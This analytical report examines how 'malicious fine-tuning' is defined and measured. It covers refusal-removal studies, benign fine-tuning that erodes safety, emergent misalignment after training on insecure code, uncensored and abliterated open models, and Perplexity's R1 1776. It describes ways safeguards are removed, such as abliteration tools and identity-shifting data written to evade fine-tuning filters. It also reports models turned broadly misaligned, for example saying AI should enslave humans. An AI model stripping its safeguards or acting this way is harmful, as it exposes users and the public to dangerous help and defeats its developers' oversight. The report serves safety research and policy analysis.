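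An average over categories like these is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests concern insults, petty fraud and similar matters, and 100 concern weapons. A model that answers the first 900 perfectly and refuses the rest scores 0.9, while a far more dangerous model that refuses the 900 and gives expert instructions for the weapons scores 0.1.

Zloczower and colleagues also limited answers to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which is enough for a threatening letter but not for guidance through a long technical project. The grader is a small language model, which can recognise an answer that looks useful but can't check whether the instructions would work. Unlike OpenAI's biology evaluations of gpt-oss, these tests don't compare the model with human experts or with what a person could find without it. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has stopped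 refusing, but weak evidence that it could help anyone cause mass harm.

### Teaching back what a developer left out

The tests in *Deep Ignorance* instead measure whether someone can teach a model dangerous knowledge that its developer kept out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on the full data and the others on filtered data. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a list of biological vocabulary. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, many of them harmless.

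O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are close to biological weapons work but harmless in themselves. A test-taker can score 46% on the standard version by always picking the longest answer, so they also used a smaller set without the questions that other models had answered correctly from the options alone.

These models had never been through instruction training, let alone refusal training, so there were no refusals to remove. The attack was further training on scientific text about the missing subjects. This text contains no criminal requests or answers to them, and a biosecurity institute might train a model on the same material. Without knowing the modifier's purpose, we can't distinguish the attack from ordinary capability training.

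The filtered models resisted about 300 million tokens of this text. O'Brien and colleagues also retrained their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, to imitate someone modifying a model for a harmless purpose. This didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects. But models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject it has already learned, quickly lost their protection. So a modifier can bring back dangerous knowledge by accident if the developer only suppressed it.

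O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this resistance is enough. Once an attacker has the equipment and skill for a short attack, a longer one requires little more. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, and they cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests. Those datasets are a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous data, whose cost is unknown.

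Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. Circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tested worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. They note that the benefit to an attacker may be small, because anyone who can find the passage can also read it.

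Like OpenAI's written tests, WMDP-Bio is only a proxy, because it measures knowledge of facts and not the ability to produce a weapon.

A filtered model could pass this test and still fail the one that Zloczower and colleagues use. After a little fine-tuning, it might write fraudulent letters and abuse on request but still lack knowledge about pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because a model can only get it from a small share of documents. Toxic or compliant behavior doesn't require precise knowledge, and models trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to retrain. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence similarly. So a claim that a model "resists malicious fine-tuning" could be true of its knowledge even if fine-tuning removes its refusals.

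### Losing refusals by accident

Zloczower and colleagues assume a deliberate attacker. The best-known evidence that nobody needs to intend the result comes from 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used three kinds of data:

- Explicitly harmful examples paired harmful requests with answers that fulfilled them.
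- Identity-shifting examples contained nothing harmful, but taught the model to think of itself as an assistant that always obeys. The researchers wrote these to get past the filters that companies run on customers' training data.
- Benign data came from three public datasets that developers commonly use to make models more helpful: Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct.

GPT-4 then graded each model's answers to the 330 prohibited requests from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst grade before and after training. For the identity-shifting data, it shows the highest share that Qi and colleagues recorded.

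| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% to 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on harmful data damaged safety training much more than fine-tuning on benign data, but GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the benign Alpaca dataset still gave the worst possible answer to nearly a third of the prohibited requests. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a model into a chatbot for high-school students, relies on the original safety training, and doesn't notice that fine-tuning has removed some of it.

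These models are old, but the problem also affects newer ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later studies that found the same loss after training on ordinary instruction data, along with several explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Another is that its effects depend on a small part of the weights, which unrelated training can easily disturb. A third is that fine-tuning moves a model back towards what it learned in pre-training, which used far more data. Other explanations focus on the fine-tuning examples, either how closely they resemble the ones used for safety training or particular features of their content.

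Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this loss. When Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to label the sentiment of short texts, its harmfulness barely changed. They deliberately chose gentle training for this experiment, so it shows that safe fine-tuning is possible for a narrow task, but not how often people achieve it in practice.

In the same survey, Huang and colleagues report that mixing harmful examples into the sentiment data made the model more harmful but left it about as good at labelling sentiment. A company that tests its model only on its own task would therefore not notice the problem.

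Precautions help somewhat. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data raised its share of worst-grade answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the data, the share was about 20%. A modifier who took this precaution would still have made the model less safe, and it would be a little unfair to call that person careless.

Qi and colleagues also note that an attacker who knows harmless data can weaken refusals might search for the harmless dataset that weakens them most. The attacker's files would look like those of a well-meaning developer. Zloczower and colleagues, by contrast, trained models on thousands of harmful answers to study defences, and they don't release the resulting models. Training data is therefore an unreliable guide to intent, whether the data is harmful or harmless.

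### Harmful answers to innocent questions

The studies so far tested how models answer harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, studied models that give harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers unrelated to programming, such as telling users that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a woman who complained about her husband.

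Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On questions chosen to bring out the behaviour, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. For GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates don't measure how often an ordinary user would run into the behaviour. Weaker models hardly showed the effect, which suggests that it grows with ability.

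The comparison with refusal removal matters most for the definition. Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and these complied without becoming broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models mostly still refused explicit harmful requests but gave strange and malicious answers to other questions. A test of only harmful requests, like the one in the 72 runs, could therefore miss much of what is wrong with an insecure-code model. The innocent questions would not identify a model that merely answers everything.

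In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example for a lesson on security. The broad misalignment did not appear. They hypothesize that the misalignment comes from the intent the training examples imply on the assistant's part, such as hiding flaws from an unsuspecting user, and not simply from the examples' content, though they say that much about the causes remains unexplained. This implied intent does not depend on what the person running the training wanted.

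Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. These datasets caused misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases, according to Betley and colleagues' summary. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that they produce the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, three families of open-weight models, and that a very small change to the weights can be enough. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model that had never been through post-training, so it doesn't depend on how a company taught its model to behave.

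A modifier who knows about the problem can't easily predict the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with much worse results on some questions than others. None of the several training schedules they tried taught the narrow task as well while clearly preserving better behaviour elsewhere. However, a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning gave some indication of which questions it would later answer badly, so a modifier could perhaps get a partial warning.

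Inspecting the data is not a complete safeguard either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, even though someone who downloaded them would see lists of ordinary numbers.

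The accidental cases differ in how much a modifier could have known. A company that trains a model on bad medical advice could have caught the mistake by reading the data. A company that trains on the number sequences is unlikely to notice a problem until it tests the finished model, and then only if it asks the right questions.

### Definitions that cover careless modifiers

If malicious fine-tuning means any training that makes a model's answers more harmful, then the retailer with its customer-service transcripts and the company with the school chatbot have both done it. This definition is easy to apply, and it fits the harm that users face, because a student who gets dangerous advice from the chatbot is at the same risk whether or not the company meant well.

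But an effect-based definition needs a threshold, and the research doesn't provide one. If any increase in harmfulness counts, all five benign training runs in Qi and colleagues' table are malicious. If the threshold is the worst grade on 50% of answers to prohibited requests, none of them are, and neither is a modified model that gets that grade on 49%. The definition would also have to specify the test questions, since a model fine-tuned on insecure code might pass on one set and fail on another.

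Researchers differ in how they treat people who modify a model carelessly. Zloczower and colleagues use "malicious fine-tuning" for training on harmful data and treat the damage from benign fine-tuning as a related finding. Casper and colleagues cite "malicious or negligent downstream use" as a reason to build tamper-resistant models, which covers both groups but labels them separately.

Huang and colleagues take the broadest view of the threat. They call customers who unknowingly upload harmful examples to a company's fine-tuning service "unintentional attackers", which would be a serious accusation outside a technical paper. They believe such uploads are more common than deliberate ones, but give no figures. They also treat a dataset with no harmful examples as a special case of the same threat.

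Researchers who test defences have a good answer to complaints about such language. They need a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and wants to achieve, but they don't need to judge any real person. The attacker in the 72 runs is a training program. If Zloczower and colleagues replaced "malicious" with "harmful-data" throughout their paper, none of its numbers would change. An attacker's motive matters only because it determines what they will try, and a cautious developer should assume they will try whatever works.

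I think this answer is right about individual experiments, but it doesn't make the choice of threat model neutral.

Testing a defence only against harmful training data does not show whether it would survive harmless training like the retailer's. Harmless Wikipedia text, for example, was enough to undo circuit breaking. A self-destructing model, designed to collapse under harmful training, might also become less useful to a hospital that intended no attack but had missed a few harmful examples in its training data. Huang and colleagues therefore list two goals for a defence: the model should stay safe, and it should perform about as well on the customer's own task as it would have without the defence.

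The answer also fails when people outside research read the results. The 72 runs show how the defences held up against continued training on harmful answers. The researchers did all of that training themselves, and their study contains no information about how many other people do the same, or why. But a legislator who reads that malicious fine-tuning succeeded in all 72 runs could take it as evidence about how criminals behave.

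## Uncensored models: removing refusals without a stated misuse

Most evidence on refusal removal outside laboratories comes from the sites where people publish the modified models. The most recent survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers Hugging Face and GitHub from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, and 1,643 applications that use them. It classes 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous. Those percentages describe only the applications, so they are a poor guide to why people made the models.

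### Makers and repackagers

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for terms that suggest refusal removal and found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold a model's or dataset's files). GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sorted them and rejected about 30% as false positives. A repository counts as an original if somebody deliberately weakened the model's safety behaviour. It counts as a compressed copy if somebody shrank an existing uncensored model to run on an ordinary computer, usually by storing the weights as less precise numbers.

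10a Labs found at least 1,055 makers of uncensored models and at least 1,011 repackagers, and only 24% of the makers also repackage. Most makers (61%) published a single model. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and 10a Labs counts 364 of them as uncensored, so its owner probably gave little thought to any particular one.

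Copies make up about two-thirds of the 12,360 repositories in the survey. Their publishers only rounded the weights of models whose refusals had already been removed. But many people run the copies, which stay available even if Hugging Face removes the original. The account huihui-ai published 192 originals, from which other people have made roughly 1,800 copies.

10a Labs uses "malicious fine-tuning" to refer to one technique for removing refusals, alongside abliteration and merging, which blends the weights of several models. The term covers retraining a model, for any purpose, on ordinary conversations with the refusals deleted. The novelist who wanted help with a burglary scene would have carried out malicious fine-tuning in this sense if she had retrained her model this way, but not if she had used abliteration, even if the two resulting models behaved identically.

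In that sense, the term now excludes many uncensored models. NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those whose refusals were removed in other ways. NPR reported the finding in May 2026 in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News. In an older collection, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite, tracing 1,620 uncensored models to training or fine-tuning and 548 to abliteration.

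### Explicitly malicious or ambiguous

10a Labs searched GitHub for the names of uncensored models and related terms. The search returned 44,705 candidate repositories, of which 1,643 were applications that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing software account for 16% each.

An application is "explicitly malicious" if it is designed for hacking, fraud, generating malware, or "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". There are 411 of these. The other 1,232 are "ambiguous", meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

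The two figures add up to 1,643, so 10a Labs classed no application as harmless. The mildest label in its scheme is "ambiguous", which implies no particular evidence of harm. Suppose a law firm builds a tool to summarise witness statements and picks an uncensored model because the original kept refusing to discuss violent assaults. That tool would be labelled ambiguous at best. 10a Labs defends its suspicion of the whole group by pointing out that the missing safeguards are a deliberate design choice. That is fair, but a developer can make that choice for the same reason as the law firm.

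The boundary of the malicious class is also unclear. Security professionals hack systems with the owners' permission, and erotic fiction could count as content that exploits the absence of guardrails. 10a Labs doesn't break down the 411 by type. Among all 1,643 applications, it found 257 cybersecurity tools, 92 applications for sexual role-play or storytelling, and nine dedicated malware generators.

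A language model assigned all the labels in a single pass. No human reviewed a sample, and 10a Labs did not measure how often the classifier was wrong. It names GPT-5 as the model that sorted the Hugging Face repositories but doesn't name the one that judged the applications.

Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review GitHub applications by hand. Of 229 applications that used uncensored models, they judged 14, or 6%, to be designed for malicious services. Eleven were for role-play and three for storytelling, and one was a chatbot that imitated Hitler. They described most of the rest as having benign purposes. The gap between this 6% and 10a Labs' 25% suggests that the proportion depends heavily on who classifies the applications and with what instructions. It doesn't prove that 10a Labs' classifier was wrong, because the two studies searched at different times and in different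 ways.

The maker of a model may have had nothing to do with a plainly malicious application built on it. 10a Labs examined two hacking tools by one GitHub user, one of them advertised as a malware generator. Both run on a version of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models. The user had not modified the model any further, and the malicious part came from the instructions, connected tools and interface. Dolphin models power 499 of the applications in the survey, or 30%, and the same weights can be used in a malware generator or a document reader.

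### How many malicious models are there?

Whether removing refusals counts as malicious fine-tuning depends on the definition, and published counts of uncensored models already differ in what they include. Lin and colleagues found 11,598, but they included any model without proper safeguards, even if nobody had removed them. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had moderation mechanisms. This makes its developer, the French company Mistral, appear to be the leading supplier of uncensored models, which most people associate with hobbyists. 10a Labs' definition requires intentional removal of safeguards, which would exclude Mistral-7B-v0.1.

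In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" and found 8,608 repositories. The search also included "roleplay", which may have brought in some models that still refuse.

The table uses figures from Lin and colleagues and from 10a Labs to show how far the count can move.

| What counts as a malicious model | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
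| Any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had them | 11,598 | Lin and colleagues |
| Any repository with an uncensored original, copy or merged model | 12,182 | 10a Labs |
| Originals only | 3,471 | 10a Labs |
| Models advertised for offensive hacking or for hateful speech | At most 651 | Lin and colleagues |
| Models found in web applications offering malicious services | At most 98 | Lin and colleagues |

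The first number is smaller than the second, even though its definition is broader, partly because Lin and colleagues collected their models earlier. The 651 adds 413 models described or tagged for offensive cybersecurity to 238 described or tagged for hateful or insulting speech, and may count some models twice. The 98 are the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified behind 52 web applications, 43 of which offered services the researchers considered malicious. 10a Labs doesn't publish a comparable number for its 411 applications.

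The number of models "advertised for harm" depends on which uses are considered harmful. Lin and colleagues list ten "malicious functionalities", which include medical advice and anatomy as well as hacking. The largest category, with 5,056 models, is general uncensored content. About 97% of the 11,598 models are malicious if all ten categories count, but fewer than 6% are if only hacking and hate count.

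Anyone can check a model's advertised purpose, but a maker can avoid the label by deleting a sentence from the description. Counting models found in malicious applications prevents this, but a model can then join the list years after its release, with its weights unchanged, because of something a stranger built. Lin and colleagues could identify the models behind only 65 of 188 applications, using settings pages, online discussions and network traffic, so the count of 98 probably leaves out many models in use.

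Counting every removal of refusals as malicious is the easiest rule to apply consistently, but it makes "malicious model" mean the same as "uncensored model". Calling a model malicious would then add an accusation without telling the reader anything new about the model.

### What the altered models answer

Tests leave little doubt that removing refusals works. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that sells AI security services, tested altered models from Google and Meta. The Irish Times published the results in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code for stealing credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The Financial Times itself used a free tool called Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's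 Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered Llama then answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin, which the original had refused to discuss.

The newspaper reported that the models responded, but not whether their answers were correct or would have helped anyone. The answers also differ in how much they add to freely available information. Toxicology references already list lethal doses, for example, whereas a story depicting child abuse is harmful in itself, regardless of how well it is written.

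Sokhansanj tested this more systematically, putting 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched his own judgement of whether the model had complied in 99.7% of a sample of 300. The 80.0% is best treated as approximate, because an earlier version of the paper gave 74.1%, the figure 10a Labs cites, and the journal published a two-page notice on the article in January 2026. The requests covered harmful instructions, bias, misinformation and breaches of European or Chinese rules, and few of them came close to mass harm.

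Lin and colleagues compared abliterated models with their originals and found that compliance with harmful requests rose from 12.5% to 68.0%. The abliterated models still did not comply with almost a third of the requests, so "uncensored" describes the maker's aim better than the result.

CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, reported on a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism that found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on abliterated models. NCITE (2026) describes how its researchers demonstrated the same thing to members of Congress on 22 April 2026 by letting them watch altered models respond. Afterwards, Representative Andy Ogles said that such software was readily available "on kind of the black market right now". WNYC's version of the NPR report notes that Hugging Face and GitHub, where the models are available, are not black markets. This matters because someone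 who obtains a model on a black market has probably gone looking for something illicit, whereas downloading one from Hugging Face is weak evidence of such intent.

### Why people make them

Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, gives his reasons in an undated essay, *Uncensored Models*. He concedes that a popular public chatbot should resist dangerous questions, and says that spreading bomb-making instructions is not a worthy goal. He objects to having no alternative. Many chat models were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and he argues that they therefore absorbed one company's view of what is acceptable, along with the assumptions of American popular culture. He thinks people of different religions and political parties should be able to have models that suit them, and that anyone who wants to build one needs an unaligned model to start from.

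He also complains that refusals interfere with legitimate work. Novels contain murderers and torturers, adults may lawfully write erotic role-play, and a person can be curious about how a bomb works without wanting to build one. He argues that software on his own computer should do what he asks, as his toaster and his car do. The essay concludes that users are responsible for what they do with the output, as they are with a knife or a lighter.

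The Dolphin developers make a more practical case to businesses. According to a copy of the model card for *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, companies behind closed models control the instructions that frame every conversation, change or withdraw versions that customers depend on, apply one standard of alignment to every use, and can see customers' queries. A business could address three of these complaints by running an ordinary open-weight model, with its refusals intact, on its own machines. Only the complaint about alignment is a reason to remove refusals.

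Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, makes a political argument. He told NPR that very few entities decide what AI models may discuss, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He says existing power structures will become permanent if only powerful people have unrestricted models. He compares a model to a search engine and regards criminal use as a consequence of models being tools.

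The makers chose to publish these reasons, and a maker with worse motives could publish the same ones. But the reasons aren't implausible, and some of the people most worried about uncensored models accept part of the case for them. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Alice says it has abliterated six model families itself to compare their answers.

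Developers also remove refusals for commercial reasons. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and a related model for role-play followed. The card for *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* describes the goal of that second project as "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B". Venice reports that the first model refuses 2.2% of requests. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged versions of it on Hugging Face. It also found 77 GitHub repositories that use either that model or Venice's paid service, including coding assistants and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot known for its criminal customers. Such a clone can appear without the company or the developer intending it.

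### Access for people who mean harm

Opponents of uncensored models worry that publishing them removes a barrier for everybody at once. They seldom claim that the makers are criminals. According to an article in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, part of the danger is that people can easily get these models from widely used sites, sometimes with a few clicks.

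If owning a computer entitles Hartford to a model that obeys him, as his toaster comparison suggests, it entitles him only to modify his own copy. Publishing that copy affects other people, and to defend that he relies on a comparison with a knife, which a shop may sell although some customers will misuse it. Whether this second comparison holds depends on how much harm the model makes possible and how much of that harm would happen anyway. A model that writes vulgar stories is much more like a kitchen knife than one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

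Removing refusals used to take some knowledge of a model's internal workings, but Heretic reduced it to a command. 10a Labs counted about 89 original uncensored models published a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the following four and a half months. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that the job once needed "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person.

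Weidmann claims that people have used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models and that users have downloaded these 13 million times. Nobody has published an independent check. At the rates 10a Labs measured, Heretic would have produced roughly 1,200 original models by May 2026, so he may be counting compressed copies too, or production may have sped up in the spring. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use the models because, as Sokhansanj points out, someone who runs a model on a newly rented server has to download it again each time. The repositories in his collection had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, only slightly more than one ordinary Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

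Making refusals easier to remove may not lead to wider use of uncensored models. New GitHub applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the rise began before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links it instead to the growth of Ollama, a program with its own library of models that people can install with one command. If that is right, people who want an uncensored model benefit more from a convenient copy than from a better tool for making one. This fits the opponents' general point about access, and it also means that the thousands of models Heretic has added may matter less than a few easy-to-install ones that were already available.

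The argument about access also holds only if refusals were stopping somebody. They probably do stop some casual misusers. A more determined person could use a jailbreak on an unmodified model or look for the information elsewhere. None of these studies estimates how many people are in each group.

### Side effects of abliteration

Fafuła's experiment with Warsaw share prices is evidence that abliteration can change more than a model's refusals, though both sides tend to talk about an abliterated model as the original without them. The abliterated models in the experiment predicted rises more often than their originals did.

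Each pair of models received identical notes about the same weeks, so the 15.4% rise in Warsaw share prices over the period is unlikely to explain the altered models' greater optimism. The difference persisted in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 percentage points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Fafuła had also registered the prediction of greater optimism before he ran the experiment, which makes a chance finding less likely.

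On a scale from 0 to 1, abliteration lowered Gemma's average stated confidence by 0.008 and raised Qwen's by 0.109. Fafuła emphasises that the two moved in opposite directions, and statistically they did, but Gemma's change is so small that few users would notice it. Abliteration also reduced the share of predictions for which Qwen chose a one-week horizon, from about 95% to about 55%.

Fafuła also asked each model to criticize its own decision honestly in one sentence. The abliterated versions wrote longer criticisms but used words for doubt or risk less often. The rate fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words for Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 for Qwen. Fafuła treats this result as exploratory because he finalized the word list after the run, contrary to his plan.

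Some differences between an uncensored model and its original are not caused by the edit. In the first Gemma run, the abliterated model's repository included an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled the instructions the model received. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. An ordinary user probably wouldn't notice such a fault, and might blame the model or the removal of its refusals.

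Both abliterated models came from huihui-ai, whose originals account for those roughly 1,800 copies. If its other models have similar side effects, many people are using models with those effects. We don't know whether they do, because Fafuła tested only one task, in Polish, with the models playing one role. He suggests that the optimism could be part of a more general agreeableness. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, described something that sounds similar. He told NPR that some abliterated models have a "bubbly persona" and will praise a user's idea of making a bomb. But the cheerfulness may come from the unmodified model, which is trained to be encouraging but would normally refuse such a request.

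A bias towards predicting that shares will rise isn't harmful in the way that instructions for a poison gas are, but it weakens the claim, which a well-meaning maker might rely on, that the edit affects only people who ask forbidden questions. Someone who chooses an abliterated model for privacy or on principle may get a different answer about an investment than the original model would have given.

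### What links these models to harm

The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal, and NPR collected several examples. Some users of X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get past a model's guardrails, and another user recommended Heretic. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower.

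Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models. Of the 16,106 listings they collected, 32 concerned such models, and most of those promoted applications. The listings show that criminals are interested in these models, but not that anyone was harmed, and the search could not find sellers who hide which model they use.

The most specific case Lin and colleagues describe is Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, which ran two Dolphin models under other names. Reporters had found prompts on it associated with child sexual abuse. The service prohibits such prompts and had begun to remove them, but Lin and colleagues found users trying to get around the rules. This case links identifiable uncensored models to a service with documented abuse, although the service's operators and users decided what the models were used for.

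There is very little evidence of actual misuse beyond cases like these, partly because makers cannot see what people ask a downloaded model. 10a Labs counts applications based on what their public code and descriptions suggest, without evidence that anybody used them to commit a crime. The tests by Alice, NCITE and others show what a model will answer when a researcher asks.

A proper estimate would also need a comparison with ordinary chatbots. WXXI News notes in the same report that people have used popular chatbots, with their guardrails in place, to plan mass violence and make abuse images. So even a reliable count of crimes involving uncensored models would overstate the effect of removing refusals, because some offenders would have managed with an unmodified model or without AI. In the Trump Tower case, nobody outside the chat room knows which model the person used, whether the answer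 was correct, or whether the conversation took place.

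## Refusals removed for approved purposes

Companies also remove refusals, usually for a stated purpose and with approval. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained to answer political questions that the original refused or answered in line with the Chinese government's position. AI laboratories build models that comply with every request in order to test them, and they offer vetted customers versions with looser safeguards. Some of these projects change the weights in the same way that hobbyists do when they make uncensored models, so only their purpose, the approval behind them, or the control over who uses the result could keep them from counting as malicious fine-tuning.

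### What Perplexity changed

Sherwood News quoted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, giving examples of the questions he had in mind, including "Who is Xi Jinping?" and how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price.

Independent researchers have documented this behaviour in DeepSeek's own models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's servers with 646 politically sensitive prompts, nearly all in Chinese. In some cases the servers returned an error message about risky content instead of an answer, apparently because of a filter outside the model. The downloadable version of R1 doesn't include such a filter, so Perplexity only had to deal with the censorship in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) studied that kind of censorship, using 10,030 prompts that R1 was prone to censor. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed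 to R1's training, censored about 13% of the same prompts. Because the researchers chose prompts that R1 tended to censor, this figure probably overstates the difference between the two models.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity trained R1 to answer questions about topics censored in China. Human experts listed around 300 of these topics, and a classifier picked out 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity then produced factual answers, with the reasoning written out in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned the model on them.

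Perplexity says in its model card for *R1 1776* that it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity says the model is now fully "uncensored" on such subjects and does as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning. But Perplexity chose the questions and the judges, and the findings about DeepSeek's own models only show how they behaved before the retraining.

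Perplexity removed R1's refusals and also changed some of the answers it already gave. R1 used to repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, and Perplexity taught it to answer differently. Some of these questions have factual answers, but the effect of Taiwan's independence on a share price is a matter of judgement. In the model card, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" but doesn't explain who wrote the new answers or how anyone checked them.

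The fine-tuning was also narrower than a general removal of refusals. Perplexity describes its aim only as removing political censorship, and doesn't claim to have made R1 more willing to help with weapons or malware. That could still have happened by accident, since Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The tests Perplexity describes, on political questions and reasoning, would not have revealed it.

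### A political model as an example of the threat

R1 1776 is nevertheless one of three "uncensored" models that Wallace and colleagues cite when they describe what a malicious actor could do to gpt-oss. They cite it only to show that people can and do remove refusals, and they don't accuse Perplexity of malice. Elsewhere they use another Perplexity product, a research tool apparently built on R1, as an ordinary comparison.

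R1 1776 is an odd choice even as evidence that the threat is practical. It shows that a company can train a model to discuss Chinese politics, which is quite different from training one to help with a pathogen. Another of the three examples, an abliterated model, is much closer to the threat because its makers set out to remove its refusals in general.

The citation shows a problem with defining malicious fine-tuning as training a model to stop following its developer's refusal policy. R1 1776 fits this definition, with DeepSeek as the developer. Because the definition leaves out both the purpose and the subject of the refusals, it makes no distinction between a policy that protects the public from nerve agents and one that protects a government from criticism.

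Under a definition that includes purpose, Perplexity's fine-tuning would probably not count as malicious, provided one accepts the company's stated reasons. Perplexity also had a commercial motive, which isn't malicious in itself. eWeek quotes its AI team as saying that it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the bias and censorship, and Perplexity offers the modified model on its own platform. The framework by Z.AI and Concordia AI separates malicious removals from accidental ones. It has no obvious place for this case, because Perplexity removed refusals deliberately and for a reason many people would approve of.

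Checking which refusals were removed is more useful than judging Perplexity's motives. Anyone with the weights of both R1 and R1 1776 can ask each model about Tiananmen Square and then about explosives, and compare their answers.

### Helpful-only models

AI laboratories use helpful-only models, in-house versions trained to comply with every request, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. In its biology evaluations of gpt-oss, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an adversary might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. In the cybersecurity evaluations, it used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

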